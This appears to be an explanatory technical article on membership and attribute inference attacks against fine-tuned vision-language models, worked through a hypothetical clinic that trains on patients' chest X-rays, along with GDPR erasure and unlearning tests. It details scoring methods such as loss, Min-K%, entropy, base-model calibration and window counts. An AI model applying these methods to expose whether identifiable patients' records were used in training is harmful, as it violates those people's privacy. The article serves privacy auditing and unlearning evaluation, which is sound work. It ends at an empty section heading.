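# Membership and attribute inference against fine-tuned vision-language models, and their use as a test of unlearning

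## Fine-tuned vision-language models and what an attacker wants to know

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and some text and produces text, such as an answer to a question about the image. The name also covers models that only score how well an image and a text match. Developers usually fine-tune an existing general model, which means they train it further on a smaller set of examples from the field where they want to use it. If those examples are pictures and records of people, the resulting model can leak information about them. In membership inference, an attacker with access to the model may be able to work out whether a given record was in its training data. In attribute inference, the attacker uses the model to learn an unknown fact about a person, such as a diagnosis or an address. The same attacks can help test machine unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove data,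 such as one person's records, from a trained model. They can help show whether any of that data's influence remains.

A clinic might fine-tune a VLM on its patients' chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them, so that the model can draft reports for new patients. Such fine-tuning happens in practice. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the training data for version 1.5 of MedGemma, Google's family of medical models that anyone can download, include 605,732 examples of chest X-rays and reports from a hospital system in India. Its developers say the model is "not meant to be deployed without the necessary clinical fine-tuning", so they expect hospitals and software firms to do roughly what this clinic does.

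### From an image and a question to an answer

The clinic's model has the three parts that *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes for VLMs in general. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, or image tokens. A projector converts these into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted image tokens together with the tokens of the question (words and fragments of words) and writes its answer one token at a time. Images use many tokens. MedGemma 1.5 accepts up to 85 slices of a CT or MRI scan in one query, and at 256 tokens per slice, that makes 21,760 image tokens.

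At each step the language model computes a score $z_j$ for every token $j$ in its vocabulary, which in MedGemma has 262,000 entries according to the first *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{token } j) = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that many services let their users change. At a low temperature the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, and raising the temperature spreads its choices more evenly.

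During training, the developer adjusts the weights (the numbers inside the model) so that the correct answer becomes more probable. If $x_v$ is the image, $x_q$ the question and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ the tokens of the correct answer, the loss on that example is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, x_q, x_v)$$

Suppose that one patient's report reads "left pleural effusion", that each word is one token, and that the model initially assigns the words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.36, and the loss (its negative natural logarithm) is 1.02. If fine-tuning raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the loss falls to 0.17. Most membership inference relies on this kind of fall. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because a stock phrase such as "no acute findings" will have a low loss whether or not the patient's report was in the training data.

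The sum runs over the answer tokens only. The model is conditioned on the image and the question, but the formula does not train it to reproduce them. An outside observer can therefore detect what the model retains of a patient's X-ray mostly through the text it produces when given that X-ray or a similar image.

Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every part of the model. Hu and colleagues note that some developers freeze the vision encoder and the language model and train only the projector, which has fewer than a million parameters, while others train the projector and the language model together. For MedGemma 1.5, Google froze the vision encoder and trained the language model further. A clinic with modest hardware would probably use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less computing power because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In each case the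 clinic can compare the fine-tuned model with the base model, and so can the attacker if the base model is public.

Hu and colleagues give three reasons for targeting the data from this last stage of training rather than the general data used before it. First, developers build these datasets for specific tasks, so they are more likely to contain private material. Second, the datasets are expensive to make, which tempts others to use them without permission. Third, models tend to lose what they learned early on as training continues, so the most recent data should leave the freshest traces, although this is only a reason to expect leakage, not a measurement of it.

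### Three questions about a patient

The narrowest question is whether one exact example, such as an X-ray paired with its report, was in the training data. Researchers usually define this as a game. In the version from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), a challenger trains a model on a dataset, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from that dataset (a member) or a fresh example from the same source (a non-member). The attacker can query the model and has to guess which it is.

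This game assumes the attacker already holds both the X-ray and the report. An employer or an insurer is more likely to have a scan from another hospital, a photograph, or just a name, and to want to know whether the clinic used any data about that person. Answering this broader question is called identity inference. Its answer can differ from the answer for a single X-ray, because the clinic may have left that X-ray out but trained on five others of the same patient. Hu and colleagues show that testing a set of examples together can work where testing a single one barely does, so patients with many scans are also easier targets.

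In attribute inference, the attacker knows who the patient is and tries to learn something unknown from the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, by using the model. The training data have leaked only if the model reveals more about the patient than it would have if the clinic had left that patient's record out. A VLM that correctly finds pneumonia on an X-ray from outside its training data isn't leaking that data, because it is doing what the clinic built it to do.

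Wu and Cao (2025) argue in their survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, that membership inference exposes more than attribute inference does, because it concerns the full data point with all its sensitive features. That seems doubtful for the clinic, because an attacker who can test a full record has already read it and learns only that the clinic trained on it.

How much membership discloses depends on who else is in the dataset. If the clinic fine-tuned its model only on lung cancer patients, an attacker who learns that someone is a member also learns that they have or had lung cancer. If 30% of the patients in the training data have the disease, compared with 1% of the town, learning that a neighbour is a member raises the attacker's estimate that they have it from 1% to about 30%, assuming the attacker knows nothing else. If the clinic used every chest X-ray it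 ever took, membership reveals little more than that the person once had one. The concern is older than VLMs. Wu and Cao trace membership inference to genomics work by Homer and colleagues, who showed that an attacker could tell from a database's published statistics whether it included a particular person's genome. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern about a text-only model fine-tuned on health records.

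The term "attacker" here includes auditors and patients who suspect that the clinic used their scans without permission, since both would run the same tests.

### What the attacker can see

The strength of an attack depends on what the attacker can get out of the model. Someone who has the weights can run the model privately, compute the loss on any X-ray and report, and inspect the model's internal activations. An attacker would have the weights if the clinic published its fine-tuned model or if somebody copied the file.

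Other attackers can only query a service, but it returns token probabilities along with the text. If the service will score a report that the attacker supplies, the attacker can compute the loss directly with the formula above. If it returns probabilities only for the tokens that the model generates, the attacker has less information.

The attacker is in the weakest position when they see only the model's text output, as a doctor at the clinic would. They have to judge from the wording, for instance by checking how closely the drafted report matches the real one. Hu and colleagues regard this as the normal case for models that companies offer online.

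The usual labels in the literature, black-box, grey-box and white-box, fit these three levels badly. Wu and Cao let a black-box attacker use the loss wherever it can be calculated from the model's output, while Hu and colleagues use "black-box" for attackers who get text without confidence scores. Two papers can therefore report black-box results for attackers of quite different strength. Wu and Cao's white-box attacker has the full training set as well as the weights and, as they point out, has no need to infer membership. None of their three categories covers an outsider who has downloaded the weights but knows nothing about the training data, which is the natural case for an open medical model.

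### Measuring an attack

Most attacks give each candidate a score, such as its negative loss, and label every candidate above some threshold a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

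The AUC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but Carlini and colleagues argued in 2021 that averages like this are the wrong way to measure privacy. They compared two hypothetical attacks, one that identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first is a serious breach for the people it identifies, while the second is practically useless.

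Carlini and colleagues also tested a real attack, which treats low loss as a sign of membership. On an image classifier, with equal numbers of members and non-members, it was right 60% of the time. Of the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely to be members, only 48% were. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified no members.

They recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. This practice has since become common. *LeakBoost* (2026), for example, uses it as a primary measure and the AUC as a supplement. The measure requires a lot of data. With 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single false positive, so the true-positive rate measured on a small test set can vary widely by chance.

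Neither measure gives the attack's precision, the share of its accusations that are correct, because precision also depends on how rare members are. Suppose the attacker has a list of 10,000 people who might have been patients, of whom 100 were in the training data. An attack that catches 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 5% would correctly accuse 20 people and wrongly accuse 495, so only about 4% of its accusations would be correct.

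| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Non-members | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 515 | 9,485 | 10,000 |

Of the 515 people whom the attack flags, 20 are members, a precision of about 4%. That is four times better than picking names at random, and still wrong about 96 times in 100. In general, if $p$ is the share of members among the candidates, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate,

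$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Researchers commonly test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members. With $p$ at 50%, the same attack has a precision of 80%. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that this usual way of reporting precision overlooks how small a part of the population a training set normally is. Reducing false positives raises precision far more than identifying more members does. If the attack on the clinic still identified 20% of members but had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about 10 non-members and its precision would rise to 67%.

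Stronger attacks have the same problem. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) re-examines the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues introduced. When the researchers tuned the threshold on the target model, the attack produced no false positives, so its precision was 100%. A real attacker cannot do that and has to set the threshold on shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains on data of known membership. When the threshold was set this way and members made up 10% of candidates or fewer, precision often fell well below what a confident claim about an individual would require.

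The clinic's patients are still at risk, because $p$ depends on what the attacker already knows as much as on the population. An insurer checking everyone in a town starts with a $p$ of 1% or less. A relative who knows that the patient attended the clinic that year may start with 50%. At that prior, the weak attack in the table is right four times out of five when it flags someone.

### Erasing a patient from the model

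A patient who learns that the clinic used their scans may want them removed. In the European Union, the basis for such a request is Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" by the controller, the organisation responsible for processing the data, which here is the clinic (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). The right applies only on certain grounds, including that the data are no longer necessary for their original purpose, or that the person has withdrawn consent and the controller has no other legal basis (Agencia Tributaria, Spain's tax agency, *Right of deletion*). The exceptions include public health and scientific research (Ireland's Data Protection Commission, *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*), and a clinic might well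 try to rely on either.

Deleting the X-rays from the clinic's disks is straightforward, but whether the duty to delete also covers the trained model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) was adopted that December, at the Irish authority's request, by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is responsible for consistent application of the GDPR. The EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if both the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are insignificant "for any data subject", taking into account all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. If the clinic had designed its model to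 return a named patient's findings on request, the model could not be anonymous.

In its Opinion, the EDPB lists membership and attribute inference among the attacks against which a controller might test its model, along with regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. It also warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. A failed attack therefore supports a claim of anonymity only a little, although one successful attack can defeat it. The board accepts that authorities may expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can access.

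The Opinion sets no numerical limit for any attack, but "for any data subject" is a standard about the worst-off individual. A true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate fits that standard better than an average such as the AUC. The EDPB left the special rules on sensitive data, which cover health records, out of the Opinion's analysis, so the Opinion gives a clinic less guidance than it gives a shop.

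Where a developer has processed data unlawfully, authorities can order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. They may take into account that the developer could retrain. Unlearning is the attempt to get the benefit of retraining without the cost. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, set it out as follows. The forget set $D_f$ contains the examples to remove, and the retain set $D_r$ contains the rest of the training data. Running the original training recipe $A$ on $D_r$ alone gives the retain-only model, $A(D_r)$. An unlearning method $U$ starts from the finished model $A(D)$ and tries to produce something that nobody could tell apart from the retain-only model. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between probabilities.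 Let $p_{\text{retrain}}(R)$ be the probability that retraining on the retain set leads to an outcome $R$, and $p_{\text{unlearn}}(R)$ the probability that the unlearning method does. Then for every possible outcome,

$$p_{\text{retrain}}(R) \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot p_{\text{unlearn}}(R) + \delta$$

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, unlearning is equivalent to retraining. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome may be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

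The EDPB mentions unlearning techniques only as an additional safeguard that a controller might offer, and does not state that using one satisfies Article 17. The retain-only model is a technical standard that researchers use when they check unlearning with membership inference. They can build one for a fine-tuned model. The clinic would only have to return to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning without the patient's data, whereas retraining a large general model for every deletion request is hardly feasible. Hu and colleagues put the training time of LLaVA, a widely used research VLM, at one day on eight graphics processors.

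The standard is deliberately lower than total ignorance. A model that never had the patient's records can still interpret the patient's X-ray, because it learned from other people's, and it will guess some facts correctly. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 60 people, each with 24 images and a set of personal details, and questioned Qwen3-VL-8B before and after fine-tuning it on them. On five of these people, the base model correctly answered 8% of questions about personal attributes and 29% of questions that required piecing together clues about relationships. Fine-tuning raised the first figure to 99% and the second to 71%. An unlearned model that scored zero would do worse than the retain-only model, and an unusually poor score on one person can be a clue that the developer removed something.

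Sun and colleagues also build their forget set from everything that belongs to a person. If the clinic's forget set holds only the X-ray named in the patient's request, the retain-only model will have trained on all the patient's other scans, and an unlearning method could match it perfectly while the model still retains information about the patient.

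## Attacks that read the model's token probabilities

If the clinic's model returns token probabilities, an attacker who has both a patient's X-ray and the report can submit them with the question, read the probability the model gives each token of the report, and combine these probabilities into a single score. Existing scores differ in which tokens they count and whether they compare the fine-tuned model with anything else.

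### Loss, perplexity and Min-K%

The simplest score is the loss on the report, divided by the number of tokens $n$ so that long reports do not score worse just for being long. Papers often give its exponential instead, the perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, x_q, x_v)\right)$$

Average loss and perplexity rank examples in the same order, so an attack using either one has the same AUC. The attack assumes that fine-tuning has lowered the loss on members.

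The base model might give the five tokens of a short report probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, for an average loss of 1.26 and a perplexity of 3.5. If the clinic fine-tunes the model on this report and the probabilities rise to 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the average loss falls to 0.32 and the perplexity to 1.4. The last two tokens account for 86% of the fall in loss, because the first two already had high probabilities and little room to improve.

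Min-K%, which researchers first used to look for the general training data of language models, keeps only the hard tokens. If $M_K$ is the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, then

$$\text{Min-K\%} = \frac{1}{|M_K|}\sum_{i \in M_K} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, x_q, x_v)$$

A higher score, closer to zero, suggests membership. The assumption is that a text from outside the training data usually contains a few tokens that the model gives very low probabilities, and that training raises the probabilities of such tokens in the texts the model was trained on.

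With K at 40, the score for the five-token report uses two tokens. The base model assigns them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05, whose logarithms are −2.30 and −3.00, so the score is −2.65. The fine-tuned model assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, whose logarithms are −0.51 and −0.69, so the score is −0.60.

### When there is no true token to score

Loss and Min-K% both require the attacker to know the correct tokens, and someone who has a patient's X-ray but not the report doesn't know them. The X-ray doesn't help, because the projector converts it into vectors that match no entry in the language model's vocabulary. An image position therefore has no true next token whose probability the attacker could look up, although the language model still computes a full next-token distribution there.

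*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses the model's token probability distributions. The attacker first gives the model the image with a fixed instruction, such as "Describe this image in detail", and saves the description it generates. The attacker then submits all three together and records the distribution at every position. If a service hides the distributions for the image and the instruction, the attacker can still use those for the description, because the model generated it.

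For each distribution $p$ the attack computes the Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much the unlikely tokens count. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula becomes the ordinary Shannon entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it becomes $-\log \max_j p_j$, which depends only on the most likely token. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.33 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.11 at $\alpha = \infty$. If both have probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 for every $\alpha$.

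MaxRényi-K% is the average entropy over the K% of positions where entropy is highest. At K = 100 it covers every position, and Li and colleagues define K = 0 as the single highest value. A low score suggests membership, on the assumption that a model is more confident when it continues from material in its training data. The score does not measure whether that confidence is justified. If the true token in the example above has probability 0.1, the loss at that position is 2.30, but the entropy is still 0.33. If the model wrote the description by always choosing the most likely token, MaxRényi-K% with infinite $\alpha$ equals Min-K% with the sign reversed.

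Li and colleagues tested these scores on three VLMs. For images, the members were photographs from MS COCO, which all three models were trained on, and the non-members were photographs uploaded to Flickr from January 2024 on. For text, the members were answers from the data used in the models' last stage of fine-tuning, and the non-members were texts that GPT-4 wrote to match them. Each test used 600 examples. The image AUCs below are for the positions of the generated description, and the text AUCs are for texts of 64 words.

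| Score | LLaVA 1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: perplexity | 0.667 | 0.649 | 0.661 |
| Images: Min-20% | 0.670 | 0.628 | 0.611 |
| Images: MaxRényi-100%, α = 0.5 | 0.713 | 0.664 | 0.674 |
| Text: perplexity | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| Text: Min-20% | 0.980 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Text: MaxRényi-100%, α = 0.5 | 0.835 | 0.945 | 0.835 |

Entropy does slightly better on images and clearly worse on text. Li and colleagues suggest that when a model has only recently trained on a text, the true next tokens give the strongest evidence of membership, and entropy ignores them. An attacker who has the report should therefore use a score based on its actual tokens. The text figures probably overstate leakage, because GPT-4's style alone could separate many non-members from members. They also depend on length. When the researchers cut the texts to 32 words, the AUC of perplexity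 on LLaVA fell from 0.988 to 0.779, which suggests that a one-line radiology report would be harder to attack than a full page.

The best AUC for images on LLaVA was 0.743, with $\alpha = 1$, K = 10 and the positions of the instruction and description combined. This was the best of many combinations of $\alpha$, K and position, and an attacker without known members would have to choose one without testing it. A poor choice can do worse than guessing. Perplexity on the instruction alone had an AUC of 0.378 on LLaVA, so it usually rated non-members as more likely to be members than the actual members. Li and colleagues argue that, given a familiar image and the word "Describe", the model puts more probability on starting the description at once and less on the remaining words of the instruction.

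The attack also works on damaged copies of an image, but less well. Blur and heavy JPEG compression weakened it more than brightness changes or added snow did. This matters for someone who has only a phone photograph of an X-ray, although the researchers tested everyday pictures, not scans.

Li and colleagues also ran the attack on GPT-4, which returned only the five most likely tokens at each position. They spread the remaining probability evenly over an assumed vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and reached an AUC of 0.815 on one set of images and 0.630 on another. This shows that an attacker can compute entropy from a partial list of probabilities. The scores are weak evidence of leakage, because the researchers had no record of which images were in GPT-4's training data, and an image generator had made all the non-members in the higher-scoring set.

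### Subtracting the base model's score

A raw score reflects both how predictable a text is for any competent model and how much this model learned from it. The five-token report scored −0.60 after fine-tuning. Suppose the clinic left another patient's report, made up of stock phrases, out of the training data. The base model gives its tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.97, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its Min-K% score in the fine-tuned model is −0.29, so the attack ranks this non-member above the member.

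Calibration corrects for predictability by subtracting the score that the same text gets from a reference model:

$$S_{\text{cal}}(x) = S(x;\ \text{fine-tuned model}) - S(x;\ \text{base model})$$

| Report | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual report (member) | −2.65 | −0.60 | 2.05 |
| Stock phrases (non-member) | −0.43 | −0.29 | 0.14 |

An attacker can use this attack whenever the base model is public, as it usually is when a clinic fine-tunes an open model. The attack is hard to prevent with LoRA, because the added matrices are useless without the original weights, and whoever publishes the matrices normally names the base model.

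Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, measured how much calibration helps. They worked with text models only: GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2 7B, the largest. They fine-tuned each with LoRA on 10,000 news items (AG News), 10,000 chatbot conversations (OAsst) or 8,000 medical exam questions (MedQA). From each dataset they drew 512 members and 512 non-members at random, so the two groups should differ only in membership. They compared attacks after three epochs, or passes through the training data, because validation loss was still low at that point and a sensible developer might stop there. For Llama-2, the AUCs before and after calibration were:

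| Score | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.648 → 0.705 | 0.530 → 0.583 | 0.600 → 0.609 |
| Min-K% | 0.664 → 0.731 | 0.550 → 0.595 | 0.635 → 0.674 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.735 → 0.765 | 0.687 → 0.721 | 0.689 → 0.775 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.613 → 0.718 | 0.500 → 0.646 | 0.551 → 0.646 |

Min-K%++ is a variant of Min-K% that adjusts each token's log-probability for the mean and spread of the log-probabilities at that position. The neighbourhood attack compares the loss on a text with the average loss on copies in which another model has replaced some of the words. Calibration improved all four attacks on all three datasets, although the gain for plain loss on MedQA was only 0.009. But on MedQA it slightly worsened one score that uses gradients, the direction and size of the changes that training would make.

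These AUCs are moderate, far below the 0.98 and higher in Li and colleagues' text tests, and the random split makes them more believable. They also show that a small gap between training and validation loss does not guarantee privacy. On OAsst the gap was 0.007, and the best attack still reached an AUC of 0.721. With more epochs the best AUCs approached 1, and on OAsst the uncalibrated attacks outperformed the calibrated ones. Ran and colleagues report AUCs but no true-positive rates for these attacks, so their results don't show how many members an attacker could identify with few false positives.

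They also compared the base model with two other references, a shadow model fine-tuned on similar news and a model fine-tuned on text the target had generated. Both helped some of the attacks, but the base model was generally better, and it requires no extra data or training.

A developer can reduce this leakage, though doing so can worsen the model's performance or slow its training. On MedQA, leaving two groups of layers out of the LoRA fine-tuning (the "up" and "gate" layers of Llama-2) cut the best AUC from 0.775 to 0.654, with a moderate loss of performance. Heavy dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step, also lowered the AUC and had little effect on performance until the rate became extreme. Training with differential privacy, which mathematically limits the influence of any one example, lowered the attacks' AUC to about 0.5 on every dataset. It also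 raised validation loss on MedQA from 0.95 to at least 1.09 and made training take 11 times as long. Ran and colleagues consider that impractical, though a hospital with a small dataset might accept the longer training.

### Counting short stretches of text

Calibration corrects for how predictable a text already was to the base model, but not for the vocabulary and format of the field, which the model also learns during fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on thousands of radiology reports will predict all radiology reports better, including those of patients outside the training data. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect in Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned for three epochs on 10,000 synthetic educational texts. Relative to the base model, the loss per token fell by an average of 0.393 for members and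 0.331 for non-members, so most of the improvement did not depend on membership.

Individual tokens were more informative than the average. The largest gains in probability came from terms typical of the dataset, and these gains were about as common in non-members as in members. The two groups differed most clearly on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted less well than the base model. According to Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning has to take probability away from other words to make typical terms more probable, but an unusual word in a training example loses less because training on that example partly offsets the loss. In the clinic's case, a rare finding might lose some probability in a member's report but would lose more in a non-member's.

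An average over the whole text hides such small differences behind a few huge ones. Chen and colleagues therefore count how often the fine-tuned model does better, and ignore by how much. Let $\Delta_j$ be the base model's loss on token $j$ minus the fine-tuned model's loss. For every window of $w$ consecutive tokens, the attack adds up the differences and records whether the sum is positive:

$$T(w) = \frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-w+1} \mathbb{1}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1} \Delta_j > 0\right]$$

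The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so $T(w)$ is the share of windows in which the fine-tuned model has the lower loss. The final score averages $T(w)$ over several window sizes, most of them short.

Suppose a member's report has per-token differences of 0.2, 0.2, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and a non-member's has 4.0, −0.2, −0.1, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. The 4.0 might come from a heading that appears in all the clinic's reports. The averages are 0.12 for the member and 0.55 for the non-member, so a calibrated loss attack wrongly ranks the non-member as more likely to be a member. With windows of two tokens, all five sums are positive for the member but only one of five is for the non-member, because the outlier affects only the window that contains it.

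Across eleven text datasets, the window method had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best of thirteen other attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 14.6% of members instead of 5.2%. On the educational texts, its AUC was 0.837, compared with 0.568 for loss alone, 0.595 for Min-K% and 0.703 for the best calibrated attack. The gain is large, but it would still not justify accusing individuals from a broad list. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, 100 of them members, using the method at a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 15 correct accusations and 99 wrong ones.

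The calculation would apply unchanged to a VLM, since it needs only the loss on each token of the answer, which the attacker can compute with the image as input. Chen and colleagues think a similar analysis could be useful for VLMs, but they did not test any. Short answers are an obvious obstacle. A 200-token radiology report contains 196 windows of five tokens, while an answer such as "yes" or "left lung" leaves almost nothing to count.

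The window method and LoRA-Leak's attacks need the model's probabilities for text that the attacker supplies. Ran and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither OpenAI's platform nor Hugging Face's hosted endpoints returned these probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that vLLM, a common program for running models on one's own server, has an option to return them. A clinic that hosts its own model could therefore expose more than a large commercial service, depending on how it configured the software.

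### FiMMIA: changing the words and keeping the image

The neighbourhood attack in LoRA-Leak compares a model's loss on a text with its loss on slightly altered copies. If the model has memorised the text's exact wording, swapping a few words should raise the loss more than it would for an unfamiliar text. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) extends this idea to models that take images, video or audio, and uses a neural network trained to interpret the result.

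For each example the attacker makes 24 altered copies of the text by masking and refilling words, or by deleting, duplicating or swapping tokens. The image stays the same. For copy $k$, the attack records two differences from the original: the change in the target model's loss, $\Delta L_k$, and the change in meaning, $\Delta e_k$. The change in meaning comes from a separate model that turns each text into a vector. It lets the network distinguish a rise in loss that follows from a drastic edit from one that follows from a trivial edit. After rescaling the loss differences to a common range, the network $f$ estimates for each copy the probability that the target trained on the example, and the attack averages the estimates:

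$$A = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{k=1}^{24} f(\Delta L_k, \Delta e_k)$$

The attacker gets labelled examples to train $f$ by fine-tuning their own model. This is a form of shadow-model attack, although one shadow model is enough. Emelyanov and colleagues fine-tuned VLMs of 3 to 12 billion parameters with low-rank adapters on the image tasks of MERA, a Russian benchmark of multiple-choice and short-answer questions. They don't state the number of epochs.

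When the shadow model and the target were the same VLM, the AUC for images was between 0.962 and 0.997, and the attack found 85% to 98% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. Transfer to other VLMs was uneven. A network trained on Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B reached an AUC of 0.995 on Gemma-3-12B, but one trained on Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached only 0.658 on Gemma-3-4B and found 6.2% of members at the same false-positive rate, where guessing would find 5%. The average AUC over all 36 pairs of shadow and target models was 0.887. An attacker who knows the clinic's base model can avoid the transfer problem by fine-tuning a copy of it.

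The video results need more caution. For one pair of models, the paper reports an AUC of 0.536 and a true-positive rate of 60% at a false-positive rate of 5%. These figures cannot all be right, because those two rates imply an AUC of at least 0.57.

It is also unclear how far the image results measure membership. According to the paper, the positive examples used to train $f$ came from a model fine-tuned on the data, and the negative examples came from a model that had not been. Telling those models apart is easier than telling members from non-members within one fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning on Russian exam questions changes the loss on all such questions. The high AUC may therefore come partly from $f$ detecting that a model has been adapted to the benchmark. Emelyanov and colleagues acknowledge a related point, that the models' adaptation to a very new domain may have raised the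 scores. The decisive test for the clinic would use reports from its own archive, some in the training data and some held out at random.

The researchers also applied the Russian-trained network to English datasets and compared its results with those of MM-Detect, an existing method for finding benchmark questions in a model's training data. They say the two methods agree almost entirely, but if flagging more than 10% of a dataset counts as finding a leak, the results match in only about seven of twelve cases. In all twelve, it was unknown whether the data had leaked.

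The experiments altered only the text, so they show how well a VLM remembers the wording that accompanies an image. Someone with an X-ray but no report could not use the attack in this form. The software would also allow altered images, but the experiments did not include any.

### Scoring the text with and without the image

Attacks developed for text models can fail on VLMs even when the attacker has everything the attacks require. *Lost in Modality* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, 2025) applied six scores designed for text, including loss, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and a calibrated loss, to two models each from the DeepSeek-VL and InternVL families. The members were illustrated school science questions from the training split of ScienceQA, which the developers had used in training. The non-members came either from the ScienceQA test split or from AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. The researchers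 computed each score twice, once with the image and once with the image masked.

| Model and score | ScienceQA test: text only → with image | AI2D: text only → with image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL, loss | 0.475 → 0.487 | 0.666 → 0.655 |
| DeepSeek-VL, Min-K% | 0.482 → 0.502 | 0.715 → 0.409 |
| InternVL 2.5, loss | 0.516 → 0.507 | 0.674 → 0.593 |
| InternVL 2.5, Min-K% | 0.494 → 0.484 | 0.555 → 0.383 |

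None of the six scores distinguished members from the ScienceQA test questions, with or without the image. All 48 AUCs lay between 0.473 and 0.530, and adding the image never changed one by more than 0.03. The AUCs were much further from 0.5 when the non-members came from AI2D, but members and non-members were then from different datasets, so a score could separate them without detecting training.

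In the AI2D comparison, the image often changes which dataset scores as more familiar, but leaves plenty of difference between the two. This reading fits the numbers better than Tong and colleagues' conclusion that the image masks the signs of membership. The lowest AUC they found with images was 0.286, and an attacker who knew to reverse the score would get 0.714, which is just as far from chance.

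The failure on ScienceQA doesn't show that the clinic's patients are safe. ScienceQA was a small part of the large general collections used to train these models, whereas a clinic would fine-tune on a narrow dataset just before releasing its model. Tong and colleagues add that the test questions may also have been in the training data, in which case some of the supposed non-members were members. The choice of text may matter too. They scored the question and the list of possible answers, but the usual training loss for a VLM covers only the tokens of the correct answer. If the developers trained their models that way, the scores mostly measured text that the models had never learned to reproduce. An attacker on the clinic's model would score the report, because fine-tuning directly trains the model to produce it, and would include the X-ray, because the model had the X-ray as input when it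 learned the report's probabilities.

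## Attacks that see only the model's answers

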